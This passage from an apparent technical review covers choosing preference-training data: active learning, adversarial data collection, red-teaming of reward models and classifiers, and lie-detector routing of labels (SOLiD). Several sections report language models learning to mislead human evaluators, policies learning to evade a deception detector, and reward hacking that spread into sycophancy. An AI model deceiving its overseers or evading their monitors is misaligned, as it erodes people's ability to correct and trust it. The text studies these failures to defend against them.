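DPO moves the policy toward the winning response and away from the losing one, so it needs pairs where doing so reliably improves the policy. A wide quality gap between the responses helps, as does a good winner, but InfoMax's pairs had neither. Its winners had an average rating of 3.67, lower than the 4.04 average for all responses in the random pairs. The large recent models nearly always wrote good responses, which made their scores easy to predict, so InfoMax mostly chose responses from smaller, older models whose quality varied unpredictably.

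A reward model has to score whatever the policy writes later, including responses of middling quality, so it needs varied training data, which random pairs provide and the fixed pairing does not. A reward model trained only on responses from one large and one small Qwen model could predict every label by recognizing the large model's style, which would help little in scoring other models' responses. Melikidze and colleagues also attribute the fixed pairing's low score to a lack of diversity.

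These different needs explain much of the dispute. Zhao and Jun measure how well a reward model predicts which response is preferred, while Geng and colleagues measure how good a policy becomes. They also use "informative" differently, since a label that settles which of two similar responses is better may still do little to help a policy write better ones.

Asghari and colleagues' pipeline combines pairs that the reward model is uncertain about with pairs that have a wide gap in score. The policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, and the labeler compares the two for which the ensemble's predictions vary most. After the reward model has learned from the label, the policy trains on that pair and also on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16, which need no label. However, the highest of 16 scores is more likely than most to be an overestimate, so the policy may learn from the reward model's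 mistakes.

Like Fisher information, their measure gives nearly identical responses a low score. For a prompt asking whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

### Batches that repeat themselves

Suppose the pool contains 40 questions about Welsh shop notices and the reward model has never seen Welsh. All 40 get high selection scores, so a batch of the highest-scoring comparisons may include all of them. The model could have learned most of what the group offers from a few labels, but the scores cannot reflect that until the model retrains on those labels.

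Scoring whole batches would solve this in principle, but there are about 2.6 × 10^23 ways to choose 10 comparisons from 1,000. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, proposed a cheaper method called BAL-PM. It adds a term to the information gain U that rewards variety among the prompts:

score = U + β × (log D − ψ(n + 1) / d)

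A language model turns each prompt into a list of d numbers, so that similar prompts lie close together. D measures the distance from a prompt to its near neighbors in the pool, and n is the number of prompts in that neighborhood that the method has already chosen. ψ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm, and β sets the weight given to variety. The term in parentheses estimates how much a prompt would add to the entropy of the chosen set, which is how widely the set spreads over the space of prompts.

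BAL-PM fills the batch one comparison at a time and updates n after each choice. The first choice in a neighborhood lowers the term for the remaining prompts there by 1/d, the second by 1/(2d), and so on. U stays fixed until the whole batch has labels, because updating it would require retraining.

Melo and colleagues used the same pool of Reddit summaries as Gleave and Irving. It has about 14,000 prompts, and many comparisons share a prompt. When they selected by information gain alone, only about 70% of the prompts in a batch were distinct. With BAL-PM, nearly all were distinct until new prompts began to run out. BAL-PM also needed fewer labels than random selection, while information gain alone had no advantage over random selection on this dataset.

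They suggest that repetition helps explain why Gleave and Irving found no benefit. This explanation is only partly convincing, because Gleave and Irving chose each comparison from a fresh random draw of 16, which should have limited repetition. The lack of diversity in their ensemble is still a likely cause.

The two 2026 pipelines prevent exact repetition more simply, by taking one pair of responses from every prompt. But every prompt then needs a label, including all 40 about Welsh shop notices. Both teams leave the choice of prompts to future work.

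### Questions the model cannot learn

Melo and colleagues warn that selecting for variety could lead BAL-PM to favor nonsensical prompts if these are scattered far from everything else. In *Mind Your Outliers!*, an earlier study of questions about images, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) found a related problem with sensible questions. They tested eight active learning methods with five models on four datasets, and the methods generally did no better than random selection and sometimes did worse.

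To find out why, Karamcheti and colleagues trained a model on the full dataset and recorded its confidence in the correct answer on each pass through the data. For about 25–30% of the examples, confidence stayed low throughout. They sampled 100 of these examples from each of two datasets, and all belonged to recognizable groups. Some questions required reading text in the image, such as "What is the first word on the black car?" Others required outside knowledge or several steps of reasoning. Some were underspecified, such as a question about what was on a shelf that held several objects. They call these groups collective outliers.

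Every kind of method selected these questions, but for different reasons. Uncertainty sampling selected them because the model had low confidence in its answers, disagreement methods because the model's predictions varied, and methods that favor variety because the questions looked unlike the examples already labeled. Since the model failed to learn from the labels, the questions continued to look informative and the methods kept selecting them.

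When the researchers removed half the pool, starting with the examples hardest for the model to learn, active learning became two to three times as label-efficient as random selection. Removing 25% or 10% helped less. This confirmed the diagnosis, but removing outliers this way is not a practical remedy, because finding them required labels for the entire pool.

Which examples belong to these groups of outliers changes as models improve. Current models can usually read a word on a car, but no model can determine which object an underspecified question refers to. In 2026, InfoMax favored small, erratic models, which shows that selecting by uncertainty can still direct labels to examples of little use for training. Mixing in some random comparisons limits the number of labels wasted this way, since random selection takes outliers only in proportion to their share of the pool.

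### Batch size and retraining

Smaller batches keep the scores up to date, but they require more rounds of training and more waiting for labels. Karamcheti and colleagues labeled 10% of the pool at a time, or tens of thousands of examples per round for their largest datasets. Zhao and Jun used batches of 50 comparisons in their tests on Anthropic's data. Retraining took little compute because only the final layer changed.

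Developers can also choose whether to retrain from scratch after each batch or keep updating the current model. Melo and colleagues reset their small ensemble after every batch so that what it had learned in earlier rounds would not carry over into later choices. Doing this with a full reward model and policy would take a lot of compute. Asghari and colleagues compared several schedules, including collecting all the labels before any training, retraining from scratch every 400 batches (25,600 labels), and updating the current models after every batch of 64. Collecting all the labels first did much worse than the others. Retraining more often is known to help, but each round from scratch takes more compute, so they switched to small continuous updates.

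Continuous updates can be unstable. In earlier algorithms of this kind, the policy improved for a while and then deteriorated sharply. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to the training signal for every response. Normally the signal is the response's predicted chance of beating the other response, minus one half, so a likely loser gets a negative value. Adding the constant let training continue without a lower learning rate.

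The simulated labeler answered immediately. Collecting 20,000 labels from people in batches of 64 would take about 312 rounds, or 13 days of continuous work if each round took an hour. Larger batches would reduce the waiting but could contain more repetition, which would make a method like BAL-PM more important.

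## Asking people and models to find failures

Most selection scores depend on the current model's uncertainty, so they miss cases like the Nile comparison, where the reward model is confident and wrong. Adversarial data collection searches for such errors directly. A person or another model sees how the current system responds and keeps trying new inputs until the system fails.

*Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) calculates how slowly random checks find rare failures. Fewer than one web page in 1,000 contains hate speech. If a classifier correctly classifies 95% of hateful pages and 95% of harmless ones, someone checking random pages would have to read about 20,000 to find one hateful page the classifier missed. They would also find about 1,000 harmless pages it wrongly flagged.

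The researchers instead paid online workers to submit pages that would fool the classifier, but needed several attempts to get the incentives right. At first, workers waited up to a few hours to learn whether a page had counted, so they could not tell how they were doing. Once they could see the classifier's answer immediately, many submitted harmless pages that it had wrongly flagged, because these were easier to find. Others submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong. The final version made each kind of error a separate task and paid up to 50 cents per page, in proportion to the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer. Trusted reviewers checked the submissions.

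The hate speech classifier was wrong about 27% of the submitted pages, compared with 9% of a random sample spread evenly over its confidence levels. For a classifier of adult content, the figures were 25% and 16%. These percentages leave out pages that workers looked at and decided not to submit, so they are a poor measure of time saved. In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the classifier had been 100% confident that an offensive page was harmless. A new classifier trained on some of the errors could recognize others, which suggests that workers had found whole kinds of pages on which the original failed.

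Attenberg and colleagues were more cautious about training on these errors. They warned that training a model on too many of its biggest mistakes can ruin what it learns, much as a few outliers can distort a fitted line.

### The collection loop

Later researchers used the search to produce training data, usually in rounds:

1. A writer reads a text and composes a question or statement about it. The current model's answer appears at once, and the writer earns a bonus if it is wrong.
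2. Other labelers judge the same item without seeing the writer's answer.
3. Developers retrain the model on everything collected so far.
4. Writers try to fool the retrained model, and the process repeats.

Having other people check the examples matters because a bonus for disagreeing with the model also rewards writers who mislabel an example or write an ambiguous one. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) had at least three labelers judge each item. They kept it if all three agreed, or if four out of five did after two more judgments. This removed 37% of the items written to fool a regularly retrained model and 30% of those written with no model present.

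Checking by agreement also removes many items whose labels are uncertain, but it works best when the items have a right answer. When labelers compare two responses, a disagreement with the reward model may only reflect a difference in taste.

### A randomized test

Adversarial and ordinary datasets can differ in who wrote them and what they wrote about, which makes it hard to tell whether the adversarial method itself helps. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, removed those differences by randomly assigning workers to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, a language model widely used at the time. Another tried to fool ELECTRA, a similar model, and the third wrote questions with no model present.

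Each worker read the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, wrote five questions and highlighted the answers in the text. Everyone earned 75 cents for the five questions, and workers whose questions a model tried to answer earned another 15 cents for each one it got wrong. A separate group of workers checked about a fifth of the questions. The study took seven months, cost about $50,000 and collected more than 150,000 questions from 741 writers.

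The researchers matched the three training sets article by article. If three of the five questions about an article fooled BERT, those three went into the first set, three picked at random from all five went into the second, and three ordinary questions about the article went into the third. Each set had about 11,300 questions.

The table shows the percentage of RoBERTa's answers that were exact matches after training on these sets, with and without 23,100 ordinary questions from an existing dataset. RoBERTa is a third model, which no writer had tried to fool. The percentages are averaged separately over three earlier adversarial test sets and 12 varied test sets.

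| Training questions | Adversarial test sets | Varied test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Existing data only | 26.7 | 46.6 |
| New ordinary questions | 24.3 | 43.9 |
| Random adversarial attempts | 33.5 | 42.6 |
| Successful adversarial attempts | 32.8 | 38.0 |
| Existing data + new ordinary questions | 28.7 | 47.7 |
| Existing data + random attempts | 37.0 | 47.0 |
| Existing data + successful attempts | 36.9 | 42.2 |

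Training RoBERTa on adversarial questions instead of ordinary ones raised its score on other adversarial questions by 8 to 9 percentage points, but lowered its scores on the varied test sets. The drop was larger for BERT. It scored significantly higher on 9 of the 12 varied sets when trained on ordinary questions, by more than 10 points on 6 of them.

Most of RoBERTa's loss came from keeping only the successful attempts. Adding those to the existing data lowered its score on the varied sets by 4.4 points. With a random selection of attempts instead, it gained as much on adversarial questions and scored only 0.7 points lower on the varied sets than with ordinary questions. That difference is 1.3 points without DROP, a varied set that is itself adversarial. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that trying to fool a model may matter more than succeeding. Several earlier projects had accepted only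 questions that fooled the model, which may have been a mistake.

The kinds of questions workers wrote may explain this. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so workers trying to fool it had little reason to ask for them. Of 1,130 questions that fooled BERT, 50 began with "when", compared with 148 of 1,130 ordinary questions. Questions that needed numerical reasoning became more common. Training on this mixture gives a model fewer everyday questions to learn from. The researchers suggest giving workers an ordinary question to edit, which would keep the topics closer to normal.

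### Twenty rounds

Kaushik and colleagues ran only one round. Wallace and colleagues expected the results to improve over many rounds, because old tricks stop working on a retrained model and writers have to find new ones. To make 20 rounds affordable, they used only ten paragraphs from old books. Workers wrote statements that either followed from a paragraph or did not, and the model had to predict which. For comparison, they also ran 20 rounds with no model and 20 with a model they never retrained, collecting 550 statements per round with each method.

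For the test, three of the researchers and five other specialists wrote 1,000 statements about the same ten paragraphs with no model present. The researchers dropped 21 that too many crowd workers had labeled incorrectly. Individual workers labeled the rest correctly 93.2% of the time.

For the first four rounds, the model trained on ordinary statements performed best. After 20 rounds, the model trained on statements written to fool the regularly retrained model was right 84.4% of the time. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary statements, which implies that the latter was right about 79% of the time. The model trained on statements written to fool the fixed model fell in between. Workers fooled the fixed model about as often at the end as at the beginning, while the retrained model became steadily harder to fool.

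The adversarial data also contained fewer shortcuts. A model given the statements without the paragraphs correctly predicted 75.4% of the labels in the ordinary data but only 69.7% in the data from the retrained model. Adversarial statements cost about twice as much each, but spending the same money on more ordinary ones would probably not have closed the gap, because accuracy from ordinary statements had leveled off well before round 20.

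These results only partly answer the concern raised by the randomized study. On standard test sets about other texts, the models from all three methods did about as well as the model they had started from, so twenty rounds brought no measurable harm or benefit outside the ten paragraphs. The specialists also tried to write challenging statements, so their test was not a sample of everyday ones. The advantage was smaller for a newer model, ALBERT, which made 16% fewer errors with the adversarial data than with the ordinary data (85.8% accuracy versus 83.1%).

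### Filtering out injuries

Average accuracy is a poor measure of a system whose rare failures could be catastrophic. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, studied this problem in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, using a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe. Their system had to add one sentence to a three-sentence story excerpt without injuring any character. A language model wrote the continuations, and a classifier estimated how likely each was to contain an injury and rejected the risky ones. A failure was an injury that the classifier let through.

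The first classifier learned from 166,210 labeled excerpts, mostly from fan fiction. In the first round of attacks, contractors wrote passages that they considered injurious but that the classifier rated less than 5% likely to be injurious. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased those passages. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier and suggested replacements. People labeled all the data, including the paraphrases.

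| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure without it | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary stories | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless continuations rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |

Adversarial training made failures about twice as hard to find and did no visible harm on ordinary stories. One likely reason no harm was visible is that adversarial examples made up only about 11% of the final training set, so the classifier still saw plenty of ordinary text. There is no sign of improvement on ordinary stories either, but the test could hardly have shown one. The 100,033 labeled excerpts contained only 2,447 injuries, and even halving the failure rate would have meant one miss instead of two.

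The miss rate was so low mainly because the classifier rejected anything it rated more than about 0.2% likely to contain an injury. These rejections did little harm, since the language model could always write another sentence, and raters liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones. Rejecting a quarter of harmless outputs would be unacceptable in a system that has to give one particular correct answer.

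The doubled search times also depend on who was searching. Contractors tended to submit borderline cases, such as a passage that only hinted at a past death. Researchers using the same tool with different strategies found failures that were more blatant. The classifier may have improved more at handling the kinds of examples contractors usually submitted than at recognizing injuries.

A recent test on a much stronger model shows a similar pattern. *IH-Challenge* (2026) presents a dataset for training models to follow higher-priority instructions, such as a developer's rules, when a user's message conflicts with them. Before and after this training, 127 paid workers in the United States attacked GPT-5-Mini, refining their attempts as they went. They succeeded on 36% of tasks before training and 12% after, even though the average number of attempts per task rose from 33 to 52. Adding a monitor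 that checked the model's outputs lowered the success rate to 7%. The tasks came from the same collection as the training data, so the test doesn't show how well the model would resist attacks on other kinds of task.

### Machine-found failures in reward models

A reward model's most damaging failure is giving a high score to a bad response. People can search for such responses, but the work is slow, and it is distressing if the responses are harmful. Developers increasingly use models to search instead.

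*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to train an adversarial policy to write responses that the target reward model scores above its average for ordinary responses but that a second reward model scores as low as possible. The method relies on disagreement between reward models, which Gleave and Irving found to be a poor guide to error. Bukharin and colleagues explain that a small disagreement is mostly noise, but a very large one is a good sign that the response is bad. Disagreement had almost no correlation with quality for ordinary responses (−0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 for responses from the adversarial policy, where disagreement was much larger.

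Each new training comparison pairs an ordinary response, marked as the winner, with an adversarial one, marked as the loser. No person labels these pairs. The researchers add about 1,000 of them to the original data, train a new reward model from scratch and search again. They stop after two rounds, when the search no longer succeeds.

The researchers used human judgments only to check the search itself. Four annotators reviewed responses that had fooled three leading reward models, including some with no punctuation and others with random text in the middle. They confirmed between 79% and 100% of the failures, depending on the reward model. An AI judge, Llama 405B, was less reliable. For one reward model, it confirmed only 24% of the failures, compared with 83% for people, so a developer who relied on it would have concluded that the search had mostly failed on that model.

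With the new reward models, policies kept improving for two to three times as many training steps before they began to exploit mistakes in the scores. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose from 83.3% to 84.0%. Accuracy on its difficult chat comparisons rose from 61.2% to 64.0%, while accuracy on easier ones fell from 97.2% to 96.1%. The whole procedure took about three times as much computing as standard training.

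Using more than about 1,000 adversarial comparisons led to worse policies. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the reward model overfit because the examples were too similar. A search that finds no failures does not prove that none remain, because the method cannot find a bad response that both reward models score highly.

In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) select the 5% of existing human comparisons that the reward model predicts most confidently and correctly because, they argue, these have the most influence on what it learns. Uncertainty sampling would choose these last. A language model then rewrites the winning and losing responses in each comparison, guided by the reward model's scores toward versions that reverse the predicted order. The rewritten winner still counts as the winner, so these comparisons need no new human labels, though they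 note that another round of labeling could improve the data.

The retrained reward model was generally more robust to padding, repetition and misspellings in test responses, but not to extra capital letters. On unaltered responses, its accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on another. Each test had only 512 comparisons, so the drops amount to about three and nine extra mistakes, which could easily be chance. These results and the small gain on RewardBench suggest that training on a modest number of machine-found failures has little effect on average accuracy. The main benefit is resistance to the kinds of failure that the search finds.

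That resistance may sometimes extend to other kinds of task. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) leaves the reward model unchanged and trains two other models, a hacker that searches for the reward model's failures and an auditor that learns to detect them from the reward model's internal activity. During policy training, the auditor lowers the reward for responses it rates as likely to exploit a failure. An auditor trained on one kind of task also helped suppress exploits on others. But exploits also spread between tasks, as when a hacker trained to cheat on coding tasks became more sycophantic, although nothing had rewarded it for flattery.

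Automated searches also vary in how readable their results are. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) finds that choosing word swaps only by their effect on the score tends to produce nonsense, while swaps suggested by a language model are much more readable and still fool the system. Readable failures are probably more useful for training, since a reward model can learn to reject gibberish without getting better at judging plausible text.

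### Which failures to train on

If too many similar failures make a model worse, developers need some way to choose among them. *Learning What to Fail On* (2026) describes a system that learns to make this choice. The system generates examples that make the current model fail, checks them, groups them by type of failure, and learns which groups are most useful for retraining. After each retraining, it scores its choice by the improvement on held-out data, minus penalties for forgetting and for the amount of data used. The forgetting penalty targets the kind of harm that Kaushik and colleagues measured, but it can only detect losses on cases in the held-out data.

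Many practitioners reuse existing datasets instead of running a loop. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), an interview study of 22 people who test language models for failures, ten reported doing this, some to train models and others to evaluate them or to build new attacks. Reuse avoids a new search, but an old dataset contains examples that fooled an earlier model. The ALBERT result suggests that such data can still help a newer model, though not as much. Old datasets are riskier for evaluation, since a model may pass only because its developers already trained it on the same failures.

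## Sending suspected lies to better labelers

Selection scores and adversarial searches both produce examples to label, and these help only if the labels are right. An ordinary labeler is likely to mislabel a deceptive response, and a wrong label does more harm than no label, as with the faulty Python code that passed a quick test. A developer who suspects deception therefore has to choose the labelers as well as the responses they label.

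### How often people approve wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how ordinary preference training affects people's accuracy in judging a model's output, using two tasks with known right answers. In the reading task, a model read a passage of several thousand words, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program, and students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

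Each model had 7 billion parameters. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and one trained on general chat preferences. For the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly relied on a few simple tests. The last column of the table covers questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

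| Task and source of reward | Judgments that were wrong, before and after training | Wrong outputs that people approved, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chat preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but evaluators approved their outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so the evaluators had not become careless. Some incorrect programs passed every test the evaluator wrote.

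More labelers of the same kind would not have helped with the reading task. If each labeler independently approves a wrong answer 65.1% of the time, the majority of three will approve it 72% of the time.

Better judgments were possible, though. The correct answers in the reading dataset also came from people, three to five per question, who had no time limit and did not have to read a model's misleading argument. The programming dataset had an average of 34 tests per problem, written without time pressure. When Wen and colleagues used these answers and tests as the reward, the resulting models' wrong outputs misled people far less often. But giving every output that much attention takes a lot of labeler time. The study used a single time limit for each task, so it does not show how much extra time would be enough.

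### Flagging responses for experts

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested a way to reserve expensive labelers for the responses most likely to need them. They call it SOLiD (scalable oversight via lie detectors), and it has four steps:

1. Expensive labelers mark a small sample of responses as truthful or deceptive.
2. Developers train a lie detector on those labels.
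3. The detector checks all the remaining responses. Those it flags go to expensive labelers, who can recognize lies, and the rest go to cheap labelers, who cannot.
4. Developers use the resulting comparisons to train a policy, either with a reward model or with DPO.

The expensive labeler could be a human expert or a stronger AI model. An ordinary labeler with more time would also fit the design.

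The detector computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a middle layer of the original language model at the end of a response, then converts it to a probability that the response is deceptive. Developers choose the probability above which a response is flagged. Lowering this threshold catches more lies but also flags more truthful responses. In Cundy and Gleave's data, the detector caught about 68% of lies when it flagged 0.1% of truthful responses, and about 91% when it flagged 1%. Catching more than 99% meant flagging over 10% of truthful responses.

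The data came from DolusChat, a set of 65,000 examples that Cundy and Gleave generated with AI models. Each has background information, a question, a truthful response and a deceptive one. In one example, the AI assistant of an entertainment app has a log showing that the app recommended unsuitable content to children. The chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened recently. One response describes the incident and the other denies that it happened. A response counts as deceptive only if it contradicts the information provided, which leaves little room for dispute about the right label. The detector learned from 5% of the examples.

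### How many lies the experts see

The main benefit of flagging is concentrating expert attention when lies are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 responses are lies, and the detector has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%. It flags 90 lies and 198 of the 9,900 truthful responses, for a total of 288. The second row of the table has the same true positive rate but a false positive rate of 30%.

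| False positive rate | Responses flagged | Lies among them | Lies in a random sample of that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 288 | 90 (31%) | about 3 |
| 30% | 3,060 | 90 (3%) | about 31 |

With the better detector, an expert finds about 31 times as many lies per label as by reading responses at random. With the worse one, the expert finds only about three times as many, and experts have to read almost a third of all responses. Because truthful responses outnumber lies by 99 to 1, the false positive rate largely determines how many responses the experts have to read.

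In both cases the detector misses ten lies, which go to the cheap labelers. Random checks would find them slowly, because with the better detector only about one in 970 unflagged responses is a lie. Estimating how common lies are from the flagged sample requires a correction, since 31% of that sample is deceptive, compared with 1% of all responses.

These figures also leave out the labels needed to train the detector. If the first sample is random and 1% of responses are lies, finding 300 lies takes about 30,000 expert labels.

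### The simulated labelers

No people labeled the comparisons in Cundy and Gleave's experiments. Each response instead received a fixed score, and the Bradley–Terry formula turned the scores into choices:

| Response | Score |
|---|---|
| Lie that the detector misses | 2 |
| Truthful response | 1 |
| Lie that the detector flags | −1 |

The unflagged lie gets the highest score because the cheap labelers are assumed to prefer a lie they do not recognize. It scores 1 higher than the truthful response, so it wins 73% of comparisons with it, which is sigmoid(1). A flagged lie scores 2 lower than the truthful response and wins 12%, which is sigmoid(−2). Cundy and Gleave's paper gives 5% for the flagged lie, which would require a gap of about 3. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), which tests the method on larger models,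 gives the correct figure.

If the detector's true positive rate is t, the share of all comparisons that the lie wins is:

0.73 × (1 − t) + 0.12 × t

At a true positive rate (t) of 50%, lies win about 43% of comparisons, and at 90% they win 18%. Lies lose more often than they win once the detector catches about 38% of them. A lie's average score, 2 − 3t, falls below the truthful response's score once t exceeds one third.

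A policy that never lies would therefore score higher than one that always lies, even with a poor detector. But an undetected lie still scores higher than the truth, so a policy that can usually evade the detector has an incentive to lie. Cundy and Gleave acknowledge that their method does not remove this incentive. They studied the method because they expect developers to adopt something similar to save money.

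### Comparison with random checks

In an appendix to their paper, they compare sending suspected lies to experts with giving the same number of expert labels to random responses. They calculate the average score of a lie under each approach, assuming that the policy does not adapt to the detector. If that average is below 1, the score of a truthful response, the policy scores higher on average by telling the truth. All three cases in the table have 120,000 responses and a detector that catches 80% of lies.

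| Share of responses that are lies | Lies used to train the detector | False positive rate | Expert labels in total | Average score of a lie, random checks | Average score of a lie, detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,000 | 1% | 54,600 | 0.64 | −0.4 |
| 10% | 3,000 | 1% | 40,680 | 0.98 | −0.4 |
| 10% | 300 | 5% | 18,000 | 1.55 | −0.4 |

The scores for random checks come from the formula in the appendix, although the paper prints different values (−0.29, 0.24 and 1.475). The paper's conclusions still hold, though the second barely does. In the first two cases, random checks would also make honesty the better strategy, because experts see so many responses. The detector determines whether honesty is the better strategy only in the third case.

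The second and third cases differ mainly in the cost of training the detector. When 10% of responses are lies, finding 3,000 of them takes 30,000 expert labels, about three quarters of the total. Training on 300 lies gives a worse detector but avoids most of that labeling. Cundy and Gleave conclude that a developer may do better with a cheaper, less accurate detector when lies are rare.

### What the policies learned

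The outcome depended heavily on the training algorithm. Cundy and Gleave compared DPO, which learned from the fixed pairs in the dataset, with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. Under GRPO, the policy generates several new responses to each prompt, eight in these experiments, and learns from how their scores compare. Learning from the policy's own responses is called on-policy training.

With GRPO, more than 85% of the policy's responses were deceptive when the detector's true positive rate was below about 75%. With DPO, fewer than 25% were deceptive at realistic true positive rates. The next table gives results for three policies on 100 prompts each, along with the share of comparisons that lies would win under the formula above.

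| Training method | Detector's true positive rate | Comparisons won by lies | Deceptive responses after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 15% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 23% | 15% |
| GRPO | 57% | 38% | 93% |

In the last row, the policy became almost entirely deceptive even though lies lost most comparisons. Averages over the training data are therefore a poor guide to the results of on-policy training. DPO's results followed these averages more closely, probably because the policy got no feedback on new responses and so had less opportunity to learn which lies would score well.

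The original model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, was already deceptive on 22% of the test prompts, some of which describe an assistant that outsiders are forcing to lie. A DPO policy with a rate just under 25% would therefore be no improvement, though the first two policies in the table did improve on the original. These rates come from an AI judge, GPT-4o, which agreed with human labels 91% of the time.

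Deception also depended on the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With GRPO and a true positive rate of about 70%, about 90% of responses were lies that the detector missed when the penalty was very weak, and increasing the penalty brought deception close to zero. At a true positive rate of about 90%, the penalty had much less effect. Training a reward model directly on the fixed scores made deception more likely at a given true positive rate, because that model could more easily learn the difference between flagged and unflagged lies. Its greater accuracy, normally an advantage, meant that it also learned the cheap labelers' mistakes more accurately.

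Cundy and Gleave recommend a detector with a true positive rate above 90%, a training method with limited exploration, and a strong penalty for diverging from an honest starting model. They also recommend keeping a separate monitor that is not used for labeling. If the policy has learned to evade the first detector, a low rate of flagged responses no longer shows that the policy is honest.

### Larger models

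Cundy and Gleave found no clear effect of size among models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. In July 2026, Hollinsworth and colleagues extended the tests to Llama models with up to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with up to 32 billion. They also used on-policy training, but adjusted the penalty during each run so that every policy moved about equally far from its starting model. Without this adjustment, a difference between small and large models might only have reflected how much each had changed.

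At a true positive rate of 99%, the share of responses that were undetected lies fell from 34% for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model to 14% for the 405-billion-parameter one. The Llama trend was reliable at true positive rates of 80% and above. Qwen showed a similar but noisier trend. The researchers did few runs on the largest model.

Larger models gave the detector a clearer signal, but this explains only part of the change. They were also less deceptive before reinforcement learning, and the penalty kept the final policies close to that starting point. At true positive rates of 80% or less, larger reward models were better at learning to prefer undetected lies, which pushed the policies toward deception. In a statistical analysis, the starting model's deception rate and the reward model's preference for undetected lies usually had similar weight in predicting the result. The favorable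 trend may therefore depend on larger models continuing to start out less deceptive.

Even in the best Llama result, about one response in seven is an undetected lie. The rate in ordinary use may differ, because the test prompts contain sensitive facts that the model could conceal. But the result shows that catching 99% of the lies in the training data does not reduce undetected lies to 1% of the policy's responses.

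### Detectors trained on the wrong examples

In these tests, the detector usually learned from examples similar to those it later checked. On such data, its false positive rate stayed below 3% at a true positive rate of 90% for every model larger than 1 billion parameters. A developer working on a new task may have no labeled lies from that task and may have to train the detector on lies from elsewhere.

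Hollinsworth and colleagues tried this with MASK, a dataset of about 1,000 examples in which a model is under pressure to say something false. They trained detectors on it and applied them to DolusChat. The policies ended up with about as few undetected lies as before, particularly at high true positive rates, but the detectors flagged many more truthful responses. For Qwen models, the false positive rate exceeded 30% at a true positive rate of 90%. This is the second case in the 10,000-response example, where 97% of the responses the experts read are truthful. The Llama models had fewer false positives, but still more than with a detector trained on DolusChat.

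Changing who wrote the responses caused similar problems. Most of the experiments used DolusChat's short responses, which leading AI models had written. When a detector trained on those was applied to responses the 8-billion-parameter model had written itself, it flagged more than half of the truthful ones at high true positive rates. Training the detector on the model's own responses worked much better. For the 70-billion-parameter model, this kept the false positive rate about as low as in the original setup at true positive rates up to 90%.

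The researchers got those training examples by asking the model for truthful and deceptive responses and checking them with an AI judge. About 90% of the prompts eventually gave a usable pair. This method avoids having to search for rare lies, but the model told many of the lies on request, and these may differ from lies it learns to tell because labelers reward them.

Wen and colleagues found a large difference of this kind. The detector they tested was nearly perfect at recognizing flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but did little better than chance on programs from their own RLHF-trained model. The comparison with SOLiD is loose, because their detector was built from the model's answers to a question about whether it was a helpful AI, while SOLiD's detectors learned from hundreds or thousands of examples of lies. Some of the flawed programs may also have been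 honest mistakes, with no deception to detect.

Developers are nevertheless becoming more interested in related tools. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, which covers Anthropic's team, Lindsey (2026) argues that it has become more urgent to improve and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity, because newer models can do more of their reasoning without putting it into words.

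### Rejecting flagged responses automatically

A cheaper variant, SOLiD-Defer, uses no experts after the detector is trained. Any flagged response automatically gets a low score of −1, whether or not it is a lie. In Cundy and Gleave's main setup, this would save 48,600 of the 54,600 expert labels, with the remaining 6,000 used to train the detector.

In their early results with this variant, most policies were honest at true positive rates of 80–90%, but deception rose again above 90%, where the detector also flagged more truthful responses. Hollinsworth and colleagues found no such rise. At true positive rates of 90% and above, roughly 10–20% of responses were undetected lies, about the same as with experts. Even a detector trained on MASK, with a false positive rate of up to about 50%, did not make the policies noticeably more deceptive.

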